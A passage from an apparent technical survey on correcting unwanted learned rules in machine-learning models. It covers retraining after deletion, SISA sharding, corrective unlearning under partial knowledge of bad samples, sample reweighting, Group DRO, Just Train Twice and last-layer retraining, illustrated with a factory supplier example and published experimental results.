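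The algorithm wins every comparison on image data but loses two of three on wine data. In the last of these, the two leading methods supposedly deleted about 5,200 samples from a dataset of 4,898, so their scores are doubtful too.

The forget sets are also large. To change the predictions for one CIFAR-10 class, the algorithm deleted 19,266 images on average, more than three times the 6,000 in a class. The methods compared don't include deleting the whole class, an obvious alternative because a model can't predict a class it has never seen.

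The definition of success is also too weak for correcting a model, because a prediction counts as forgotten when it changes, even if the new prediction is still wrong. This makes no difference with two classes, as in the factory, but an expert working with more classes would want to require the right answer. The experiments also treat entire classes as unwanted, whereas most unwanted rules affect only part of a class, such as landbirds photographed on water.

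## Removing training samples and retraining

Once someone has drawn up a forget set, the most direct correction is to delete it and train again. The developer starts from new random weights, keeps the original algorithm and settings, and minimises the average loss over the retain set $D_r$ alone:

$$w_r = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{i\in D_r} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The retrained model has never processed a sample from the forget set, so those samples can't have influenced its weights. However, every correction requires a complete training run. In *Forget or Fine-tune?* (de Santana and Cordeiro, 2026), which used a dataset of 310,009 food photographs, retraining a fairly small image network without the images with suspect labels took 422 minutes.

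Full retraining only guarantees that the samples are gone. Whether the rule goes with them depends on what the retain set still teaches.

### Retraining only part of the model

SISA training makes retraining cheaper and keeps it exact. The name stands for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced it for privacy requests. A developer has to set it up before the first training run:

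1. Split the training data at random into $S$ equal parts, called shards, with each sample in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no weights or gradients, so a sample can only influence the model for its own shard.
3. Cut each shard into $R$ slices. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then continue on the first two slices together and save again, until the model has seen the whole shard.
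4. To classify a new input, let all $S$ models predict, then take a majority vote or average their probabilities.
5. To delete a sample, find its shard and slice, load the weights saved just before that slice, and train onwards without the sample. The other models stay as they are.

For a single deletion, sharding makes retraining about $S$ times faster. Slicing adds less, with an expected speed-up of at most 1.5 times, because the sample is equally likely to lie in any slice. If it lies in the last slice, retraining that shard is $(R+1)/2$ times faster. Decision trees gain nothing from slicing, because a new slice can change the best split at the top of the tree and force a rebuild.

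The savings shrink quickly as the forget set grows. If $K$ deletions fall at random across the shards and the developer handles them together, the expected number of samples to retrain on, ignoring slices, is

$$N\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\big)^{K}\Big) - K$$

Suppose the factory had split its 10,000 training parts into 20 shards. Deleting one part would mean retraining on the 499 others in its shard. Deleting 20 parts would mean retraining on about 6,400, and deleting 60 on about 9,500. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up lasts only until the number of deletions reaches about three times the number of shards, which was less than 0.075% of the samples in their datasets. That is enough for privacy requests, which are rare, but an unwanted rule may rest on hundreds of samples.

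A developer who can guess which samples will need deleting can put them in the same shard. The factory could have kept all of supplier B's parts together, but then only one of the 20 models would have trained on them, and the other 19 could outvote it. Slicing also helps less with outdated rules if the slices follow the order in which the data arrived, because the oldest samples are then in the first slices, where a deletion saves the least retraining.

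Sharding also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from less data. On simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with over 20 shards. On ImageNet, a single model had the true class among its five best guesses for 92.9% of images, and sharding lowered that share by 16 points on average. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes narrowed the gap to 12 points. Starting every model from one already trained on public images helped more. With ten shards on the CIFAR-100 photographs, this brought accuracy to about four points below a single model's.

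### A test on power transformer faults

In *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried the method on locating faults in power transformers. When the insulation between two turns of a winding fails, the turns short-circuit, and the model must locate the fault from the currents. There are six possible locations: the high-voltage or low-voltage side of each of the three phases.

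Liu and colleagues simulated a 1.5-megawatt wind turbine and its transformer. They ran eight fault conditions at each of the six locations, 48 in all, and recorded 15 seconds of current for each condition. They then added electromagnetic interference to the sensor readings for one condition on the low-voltage side, as if a sensor had failed unnoticed before training. The model was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which read the currents in windows of 50 measurements.

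| Shards | Accuracy with corrupted data | Accuracy after removal | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full retraining) | 97.46% | 99.78% | 445.4 s |
| 2 | 95.69% | 99.05% | 221.8 s |
| 4 | 79.30% | 84.39% | 112.2 s |

With two shards, retraining took half as long as full retraining and scored 0.73 points lower. With four shards, it took a quarter of the time, but the corrected model performed much worse than an ordinary, uncorrected model. Each of the four models was trained on only 12 fault conditions, two per location, which was too little variety to distinguish similar currents on the high-voltage and low-voltage sides.

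Liu and colleagues grouped faults of similar severity in the same shard, reasoning that interference at one site would then affect few shards. They also knew exactly which readings were corrupted. The corruption seems to have done little harm beyond the corrupted conditions. One condition in 48 is 2.1% of the data, close to the 2.3 points that the ordinary model regained. When they corrupted six conditions, or 12.5% of the data, accuracy fell to around 87%. The study shows that SISA can drop known bad data quickly, but it is a weak test of removing a rule that affects other predictions. With two shards, SISA saved less than four minutes, though Liu and colleagues expect it to save more on larger datasets.

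### Why deletion can leave the rule in place

The factory's model predicts a 30% risk for supplier B because 300 of that supplier's 1,000 parts were defective. Since the repair, the true rate has been 2%. If the factory deletes all but $d$ of the defective parts from the training data, the retrained model predicts $d/(d+700)$, which is about 2% when $d=14$. So the factory has to delete 286 of the 300 defective parts.

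| Defective parts deleted | Defective parts left | Predicted risk for supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30% |
| 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 229 | 71 | 9.2% |
| 286 | 14 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% |

If the factory finds only 229 of the 286, or four fifths, the predicted risk stays at 9.2%, more than four times the true rate. That is just under the factory's rejection limit of 10%, so the parts would pass. With a limit of 5%, the factory would still reject all of them. Deleting all 300 removes too many, because the model then predicts that supplier B never delivers a defective part.

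SISA wouldn't help with this correction. With 286 deletions spread over 20 shards, every shard would almost certainly lose some samples, so the factory would have to retrain all 20 models.

Deleting samples gradually weakens the supplier rule, because 700 sound parts from the same supplier contradict it. Some rules have no counterexamples. Suppose 500 training images carry a white patch and all of them are labeled zero. If the developer deletes 400, the remaining 100 are still all labeled zero. The patch is now rarer in the data, but a model that simply counted labels would predict class zero from it with the same confidence as before.

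### When only some of the bad samples are known

Goel and colleagues, who first formalized corrective unlearning in 2024, tested this situation. They call the set of all manipulated samples $S_m$ and the identified part $S_f$, so the developer knows a fraction $\alpha = |S_f|/|S_m|$ of the manipulated samples. A method has to do well on two measures. Corrected accuracy is the share of right answers on inputs that the manipulation affects, such as images with the patch. Retained accuracy is the share of right answers on everything else. They varied $\alpha$ from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points and drew the identified samples at random from $S_m$.

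Goel and colleagues put a white patch on 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, or 1%. Retraining brought no improvement while $\alpha$, the fraction of bad samples identified, was below 80%, and the corruption survived even at 80%. With swapped labels, they had to corrupt 10% of the CIFAR-10 data before the harm was clear, but retraining improved steadily as they identified more of the bad samples.

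One existing method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the patch rule when only 10% of the bad images were known. It alters the trained model directly. For each weight $w_j$, it estimates how sensitive the loss is to that weight, once on the forget set and once on the retain set, using the average squared gradient. The ratio $r_j$ of these two numbers is large if the weight matters much more to the forget set than to other data. If $r_j$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the method shrinks the weight:

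$$w_j \leftarrow \frac{w_j}{c\, r_j}$$

where $c$ is a constant that the developer sets. Nothing in this step trains on the retain set, so the undiscovered bad images get no chance to teach the rule again.

The same method had no effect on the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues suspected that a few weights carry the patch rule, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. When they checked the ratios, some weights reached 800 with the patch, but none reached 200 with swapped labels, so the method had no small set of weights to shrink. Removing the patch rule also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 points. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) built a successor for planted triggers that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. It shrinks more and more weights until accuracy on the forget set falls below a preset level.

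### How regular the bad samples are

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) proposed that two properties determine whether a method works on a given kind of corruption. The first is the share of bad samples that the developer has found. The second is regularity, meaning how much the bad samples resemble one another. Random wrong labels have low regularity because they share no pattern, so the network has to memorise them one by one. Labels swapped between two classes have medium regularity, and a patch that always appears with the same label has high regularity.

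The regularity of the patch explains the retraining results. A few leftover images with the patch are enough for the network to learn the pattern again and apply it to every new image with the patch, whereas a leftover image with a random wrong label does little harm beyond that image. De Santana and Cordeiro's results for random wrong labels fit this explanation. They adjusted the trained model with between 25% and 100% of the bad labels identified, and accuracy rose steadily with the share identified.

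REM is designed to work at any regularity. It adds spare neurons to the trained network, then erases the forget set from the original part without using the retain set. Erasing lowers accuracy somewhat, so REM then trains the network on all the data to restore it. During this training, every sample also passes through some of the spare neurons, and the samples in the forget set all share the same ones. Those neurons become the easiest place for the network to store the corruption, including much of what it would learn from the undiscovered bad samples. The developer then removes the spare neurons.

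Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in each of the three ways and varied the share of corrupted images identified from 10% to 100%. The table gives averages over these cases. The middle column shows how often the model gave the correct original label for the corrupted images.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.3% | 89.9% |
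| Full retraining without the forget set | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Gradient ascent, which pushes the weights towards a higher loss on the forget set, beat full retraining on the corrupted images. Potion's averages are low because it ruins the model when the corruption is irregular. The averages don't show how much results vary with the type of corruption, and a developer who knows the type may do better with a specialised method. REM is the safer choice when the type is unknown, although the evidence comes from small images.

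All these experiments use samples with false labels or planted patterns, so the right answer for each bad sample is known. The 300 labels behind the supplier rule, however, are true. A corrected model shouldn't relabel those parts as sound, but it should predict a lower risk for parts made since the repair. The factory can try corrective unlearning methods, but nobody has shown that these results carry over to rules that were once correct.

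### Removing samples with a single update

The influence formula from the previous section estimates how the weights would change if a sample were absent. A developer can apply the estimated change to the model and skip retraining, instead of using the formula to find samples. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to spurious correlations.

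Their method first measures how much the model relies on a suspect feature. For each input $c_i$ in a set, it makes a counterpart $\bar c_i$ that differs only in that feature, then averages the differences between the two predictions. For handwritten digits in which colour usually goes with the digit, the counterpart is the same digit in another colour. For census records, it is the same person with the recorded gender changed. Gender can't be changed as cleanly in a photograph of a face, so Chen and colleagues chose the most similar photograph with the same label and the other gender.

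The correction then moves the weights once:

$$w_{\text{new}} - \hat w \;\propto\; \sum_i H^{-1}\big(\nabla \ell(c_i) - \nabla \ell(\bar c_i)\big)$$

The first gradient undoes the effect of training on $c_i$, and the second adds the effect of training on its counterpart. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ scales the step to the curvature of the loss, which makes this a Newton step. If the loss were exactly quadratic, one step would reach the new minimum. The pairs don't have to come from the training set. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues took the original samples from the test data, which gave their method an advantage over methods that used only training data.

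They also changed only the last layer of the network. This keeps the Hessian small and makes the theory more plausible, because training a last layer on fixed features is close to logistic regression, whose loss is convex. On the CelebA task of recognising blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.4% to 87.2% in 191 seconds, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.4%. The best retraining method they compared reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.4% and took about eight hours. In a test on the coloured digits, updating the last two layers gave higher accuracy than updating one, but updating three gave the lowest. A new last layer can't recover the right feature if earlier layers have discarded it.

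A single step also has trouble with large forget sets because it adds up influence estimates, which fell well short for the factory's 300 defective parts. And someone has to name the suspect feature and supply the pairs, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) took up the method as one of several strategies for biased vision models, alongside fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. Other recent methods follow an update with further training. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, show why one step can fall short. Their method, RELOAD, saves the gradient of the total loss at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient on the retain set leaves the gradient on the forget set:

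$$\nabla L(D_f) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D_r)$$

where $L$ is here the sum of the losses and not their average. RELOAD takes one step that raises the loss on the forget set, resets the weights that seem most specific to it, and then trains on the retain set. When Newatia and colleagues used it to remove the digit 8 from a model that reads house numbers, the model still favoured "8" for an example image after the single step. Its answer changed only after the reset.

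RELOAD also did well with incomplete forget sets. Newatia and colleagues planted a trigger in 100 CIFAR-10 images, and corrected accuracy was high even when they had identified only ten of them. This result is hard to reconcile with the account of Schoepf and colleagues, under which a few leftover images should have been enough to restore the rule, because the other 90 were still in the data RELOAD used for its final training. Resetting the weights may make the trigger harder to relearn in a short training run, but this needs testing. On CIFAR-100, an older method removed the trigger better but used much more compute.

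When the bad samples are mislabeled, methods that adjust the trained model can come close to retraining. De Santana and Cordeiro compared five of them on the food photographs, about 20% of which had wrong labels. The original model was right on 71.3% of test images, and retraining raised this to 74.2%. The best of the five gives every image in the forget set a random label and then trains for ten more passes. It reached 73.1% in 41 minutes, a tenth of the time retraining took. Continuing to train on the retain set reached 72.8%. They ran each method once on these data, so the small differences between methods mean little. Results are less predictable for planted patterns. *MUBox* (2025) found that even when the developer has identified the poisoned samples, success varies considerably with the type and setting of the attack.

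### What deletion costs

Deleting 286 examples of supplier B's defective parts removes 60% of the factory's 480 examples of defects. If the data include measurements, the retrained model would have only 194 examples from which to learn what a defect looks like. It might stop rejecting supplier B's good parts but also start missing defects in parts from all suppliers.

The loss is worst for rare cases. Triantafillou and colleagues use a measure of how much a model depends on having seen a particular sample:

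$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr\big[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training on } D\big] - \Pr\big[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training on } D\setminus\{i\}\big]$$

The score is low for a typical sample, because the model can learn the same thing from many others. It is high for unusual or mislabelled samples, whose labels the model predicts only if it trained on them. A filter for suspicious samples may therefore fail to distinguish a photograph of a cat labelled "chair" from the only recorded example of a dangerous fault. Deleting the photograph improves the model, but deleting the fault example leaves it unable to recognise that fault. De Santana and Cordeiro did not test the effect of mistakenly including correct samples in the forget set.

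Even samples with meaningless labels can be worth keeping. In another test, de Santana and Cordeiro mixed pictures of things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes into the dataset and gave them arbitrary labels. Retraining without these pictures lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.8% when they made up 30% of the data, and to 91.0% when they made up 60%. They suggest that the pictures still helped the network learn general visual features, and that retraining suffered from having less data. Oddly, the starting accuracy is the same in both cases, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

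Removal without retraining can harm correct samples that resemble the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes a text classifier trained on data in which every sentence about LGBTQ people had the label "normal", including the toxic ones. The toxic sentences formed the forget set. After unlearning with one method, the classifier still labeled 13.7% of them normal, but it became much less accurate on harmless sentences about the same people. A competing method left 20.5% labeled normal and kept accuracy high on the harmless sentences, so the damage depends partly on the method.

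Deleting the records of every patient with asthma from the pneumonia data would remove the asthma rule. But the retrained model would have no asthmatic patients to learn from, so it would probably estimate a new one's risk as it would for any other patient with pneumonia, which understates the danger of going without hospital treatment. The deleted records couldn't have shown this danger either, since those patients had received intensive care.

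## Reweighting training samples and retraining

Deletion leaves only two options for a training sample: it counts fully or not at all. Reweighting allows anything in between, and it also allows a sample to count more than once. The developer chooses a weight $u_i$ for each sample and retrains the model to minimise the weighted loss

$$L_u(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\,\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

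If every $u_i$ is 1, this is ordinary training, and setting $u_i = 0$ deletes sample $i$. Below, "weight" means $u_i$, and "parameters" means the model's adjustable numbers $w$.

### Choosing weights that break a correlation

A sample's weight should be how common such samples ought to be, divided by how common they are. Let $p(a,y)$ be the share of training samples with feature value $a$ and label $y$, and $q(a,y)$ the share they should have. The weight for each of these samples is then

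$$u(a,y) = \frac{q(a,y)}{p(a,y)}$$

because their weighted share is $u(a,y)\,p(a,y) = q(a,y)$. The feature gives no information about the label if the two are independent, which means $q(a,y) = q(a)\,q(y)$. If the developer also wants each feature value and each label to stay as common overall as in the training data, the weights become

$$u(a,y) = \frac{p(a)\,p(y)}{p(a,y)}$$

For the Waterbirds training set, this formula gives the following weights.

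| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 953 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 825 |

Before weighting, 95% of landbirds but only 5% of waterbirds are on land. Afterwards the weighted share is 74% for both, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird. However, the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land now carry 74% of the weight given to waterbirds, and the model may learn the peculiarities of those photographs.

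The formula also needs at least one sample in every group, so it can't help with a rule that has no counterexamples, such as the white-patch rule.

### A weight for the supplier rule

These standard weights would be a mistake in the factory. They would make defects equally common among all suppliers at the overall rate of 4.8%, so the predicted risk for the other suppliers would more than double, although nothing about their parts has changed. The engineer believes that supplier B's defect rate is now 2%, like everyone else's, and has to set that rate as the target. The simplest way is to give a new weight $u$ to the 300 defective parts and leave everything else at 1:

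$$\frac{300u}{300u + 700} = 0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = \frac{0.02 \times 700}{0.98 \times 300} \approx 0.048$$

The 300 parts then count as much as 14.3 parts, which matches the 14 that would remain if the factory corrected the rule by deletion. Deletion is a coarse version of the same correction. If the factory kept each defective part with a probability of 0.048, the loss would on average equal the weighted loss. Weighting avoids randomly choosing which 14 parts to keep, and a model that uses measurements still trains on all 300 defects. It learns little from each, though, because weighting reduces the defects' total weight as much as deletion would.

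Giving the 700 sound parts a weight of 21 would also produce a defect rate of 2%, without reducing the weight of the defective parts. But supplier B's parts would make up 15,000 of the total weight of 24,000, so the model would fit them better and the other suppliers' parts worse.

The 2% target is the engineer's assumption. Nothing in the old data supports it, and the model reproduces whatever rate the engineer chooses. A target of 5% would require a weight of 0.12. If the repair had failed, the model would still predict a 2% risk and accept every part from supplier B, and about 300 of the next 1,000 would be defective. The factory can test the assumption only by inspecting parts made after the repair.

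Reweighting also changes only how often each kind of sample occurs, not the measurements in it. Defects after the repair will have causes other than the faulty press and may produce different measurements, which the model can't learn from the old samples, however they are weighted.

### Why weights fade in large networks

The weight of 0.048 works because a model that uses only the supplier has to give all 1,000 of supplier B's parts the same probability. It can't fit every label, so the weights determine that probability. A large network with enough measurements can tell the parts apart and predict every recorded label correctly. Its loss is then zero whatever the weights are, so they no longer affect which predictions minimize the loss.

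Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep some effect, but it shrinks. In a task with two classes, let $m$ be the margin by which the score of the correct class exceeds the score of the other. When $m$ is large, the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, and

$$u\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln u)}$$

Giving a training sample a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering its margin by $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. Once a network fits all its training data, further training keeps raising the margins, so a constant shift of 5.5 matters less and less.

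The best-known experiment on this is in Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each and making 1,000 passes through the data. They repeated this with 17 different weightings, ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classed as dogs. After 1,000 passes, they had no clear effect on that number.

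On average, 82% of the models trained with different weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which raises agreement somewhat, but the weighting evidently mattered no more than the random starting point. The effect of weighting faded even when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

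When Byrd and Lipton removed samples of one class instead of lowering their weight, the predictions changed, and they stayed changed even when weights in the loss were meant to compensate. Deleting samples may therefore be more reliable than giving them a small weight when a large network is trained to convergence. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Under the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four passes, so in ordinary use training often stops while the weights still have an effect.

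Later theory explains why the fading is so slow. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed linear models whose training data a straight boundary can separate without error. For any weights within fixed limits, gradient descent approaches the same boundary, the one with the widest gap between the classes. The remaining distance after $t$ steps is at most of the order of

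$$\frac{\ln N + D + M}{\gamma\,\ln t}$$

where $\gamma$ is the width of that gap, $M$ limits how extreme the weights are, and $D$ measures how far they differ from the weights that would suit this boundary best. The number of steps enters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand steps to a million merely halves the bound. If the data aren't separable, the weights do help determine the final solution.

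Two common remedies keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Early stopping ends training before the margins have grown large. An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which limits the growth of the parameters and therefore of the margins. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored part of the sample weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, didn't restore it because it doesn't penalise large parameters. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about the L2 remedy because it makes the effect of a sample weight depend on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and they knew of no principled way to choose that strength.

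### Group DRO

Fixed weights have to be right before training starts. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts them during training to whichever group the model currently handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave it a practical algorithm for neural networks. It minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

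$$\min_w \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training samples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to 1. It repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a training sample from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the sample's loss and $\eta$ a small constant, then rescale all the group weights so that they again add up to 1.
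3. Move the parameters to reduce the sample's loss, with a step size proportional to $q_g$.

A group whose loss stays high gains weight with every round. This reweighting adds less than 5% to training time, but the developer must know the group of every training sample. For Waterbirds, that means recording the background of all 4,795 images.

Group DRO has the same weakness as fixed weights. If the network fits every training sample, the worst group's training loss is close to zero, and nothing remains to improve. The network may still fail on new samples from that group because it has memorised the few it was trained on.

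| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA-Blond | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, to convergence | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Early stopping made ordinary training much worse on the two image datasets. A network that can't fit everything has to make errors somewhere, and the average loss is lowest when those errors fall on the smallest groups. Under Group DRO, the same restriction led the network to learn features that work for all groups. A very strong L2 penalty had much the same effect. With 10,000 times the usual penalty on Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 84.6% and ordinary training 21.3%.

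Even then, Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant, to give small groups more weight in training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

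Fixed weights also did well on images once the researchers tuned the L2 penalty and the stopping time. When every group counted equally, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, however, weighting groups equally reached only 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%). Groups differ in difficulty as well as size, so weights based on size alone can overemphasise a group that is rare but not difficult.

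Group DRO is unsuitable for the supplier rule in its simplest form. If the model predicts a defect risk of $p$ for supplier B, the loss is $-\ln p$ on its defective parts and $-\ln(1-p)$ on its sound parts, and the larger of the two is smallest at $p = 0.5$. Group DRO would therefore raise supplier B's predicted risk from 30% to 50%, and set every other supplier's to 50% as well. The method is designed to find features that separate the classes in every group, not to estimate the correct defect rate, which an outdated rule of this kind needs.

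### Just Train Twice

Labeling the group of every training sample is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a first model's mistakes instead of these labels. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of passes and collects the training samples it gets wrong, called the error set. It then trains a second model from the start, counting each sample in the error set $\lambda$ times. The method assumes that a briefly trained model has learned the misleading shortcut but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions.

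On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data, so repeating the error set many times in training gave them much more weight. The exact images hardly mattered, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with another from the same group. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, and the gain was smaller.

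The developer still needs group labels to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first training run. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA when these settings were chosen to maximize it on a labeled validation set, but only 62.5% and 40.6% when they were chosen for average accuracy. A small labeled set can be enough, since 119 validation images gave 86.9% on Waterbirds, but half as many gave 76.0%. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also found tuning unreliable when validation data contain few minority samples.

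The error set can include samples that don't contradict the unwanted rule. Some are mislabeled, and the second model then learns their wrong labels more strongly. Others are ordinary defects. With the rejection limit at 10%, the factory's simple model misjudges supplier B's 700 sound parts and the other suppliers' 180 defective ones in the old data. Counting each of these parts 21 times lowers supplier B's predicted risk to 2%, as intended, but raises everyone else's from 2% to 30%. The factory would then accept supplier B's parts and reject all the others. A model that used measurements could do better, but its error set would still mix exceptions to the rule with ordinary defects.

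### Deep Feature Reweighting

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds and then tested it on the same kinds of birds on a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on such images. The network could recognise the birds but relied too much on the background.

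Deep Feature Reweighting corrects only a network's last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction. It first trains the whole network as usual on all the data, then replaces the last layer with one fitted on a small set in which all groups are equally large. To avoid overfitting this small set, it adds a penalty that sets the influence of many features to zero, and it averages ten such layers, each fitted on a different balanced selection. The name refers to reweighting features, but using a balanced set also amounts to reweighting samples, with a weight of zero for those left out.

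Kirichenko and colleagues compared this method with the other two. In the fourth dataset, CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the misleading feature is mentions of demographic groups.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA-Blond | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
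| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Deep Feature Reweighting roughly matches Group DRO with far fewer group labels and without retraining the whole network. However, it trains on the validation set, which Just Train Twice uses only to choose settings. Average accuracy also falls, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

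Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut, and whose bottom half showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training images, a new last layer could still tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut, but it couldn't when the digit matched in all of them.

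Sometimes a network computes the right feature in an early layer but loses it before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) fitted a new classifier on selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

A learned rule can also be too deeply built in for retraining the last layer to remove it. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, whereas people go by shape. On images where texture and shape conflict, an ordinary network chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

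Earlier work had suggested that fitting a new last layer on held-out data helps even if those data are as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that this happens because the network groups its training samples, but not the held-out ones, into tight clusters by class. Their measurements didn't support this explanation. The benefit came mainly from better group balance in the held-out set, and when that balance was exactly the same as in the training set, the new layer brought no improvement over ordinary training. A factory therefore can't remove an outdated rule by fitting a new last layer on more of its old data. It needs data on parts from after the repair, or suitable sample weights.

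Weights work better in a last layer than in a whole network, because a last layer has fewer parameters and often can't separate the data. But they may have to be larger than the usual formula suggests. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied two classes, of which the rarer makes up a share $\pi$ of the samples. The usual weight for the rare class is the ratio of the class sizes, $r = (1-\pi)/\pi$. If $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of retraining samples, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

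$$\rho = r + (r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

For a class with a 20% share, $r$ is 4. With five samples per feature, $\delta$ is 0.2 and the weight that balances the errors is 7. This weight grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0.4, and no weight can balance the errors at 2.5 or fewer samples per feature.

The derivation assumes normally distributed features and a squared loss, and it balances classes, not groups. In tests on photographs, Stromberg and colleagues had to replace the number of features with an estimate of how many the network used, which was only two or three. The resulting weights only roughly matched the best setting on CelebA, but with 20 retraining samples they balanced the classes much better than the usual ratio did. In their theory, weighting also works better than discarding samples from the larger class, because discarding leaves even fewer samples per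 feature. Byrd and Lipton advise the opposite for whole networks that fit all their data.

### From an expert's mark to sample weights

All these methods require someone to have recorded the misleading feature for at least some samples. In a concept bottleneck model, an expert can point to the feature instead. The model first scores an input on a list of concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then combines the scores into a prediction, usually with a linear layer. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) lets an expert mark the concepts that shouldn't affect the prediction, and then corrects the model in two steps.

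The first step, removal, deletes the marked concepts from the model. This may not be enough, because the remaining concepts can carry the same information. If the model relied heavily on the marked concepts, it may also lose the ability to do the task at all. The second step therefore retrains the model with a method called CBDebug, which turns the expert's marks into sample weights:

1. The original model scores every training sample on the marked concepts. These scores $v_i$ take the place of group labels.
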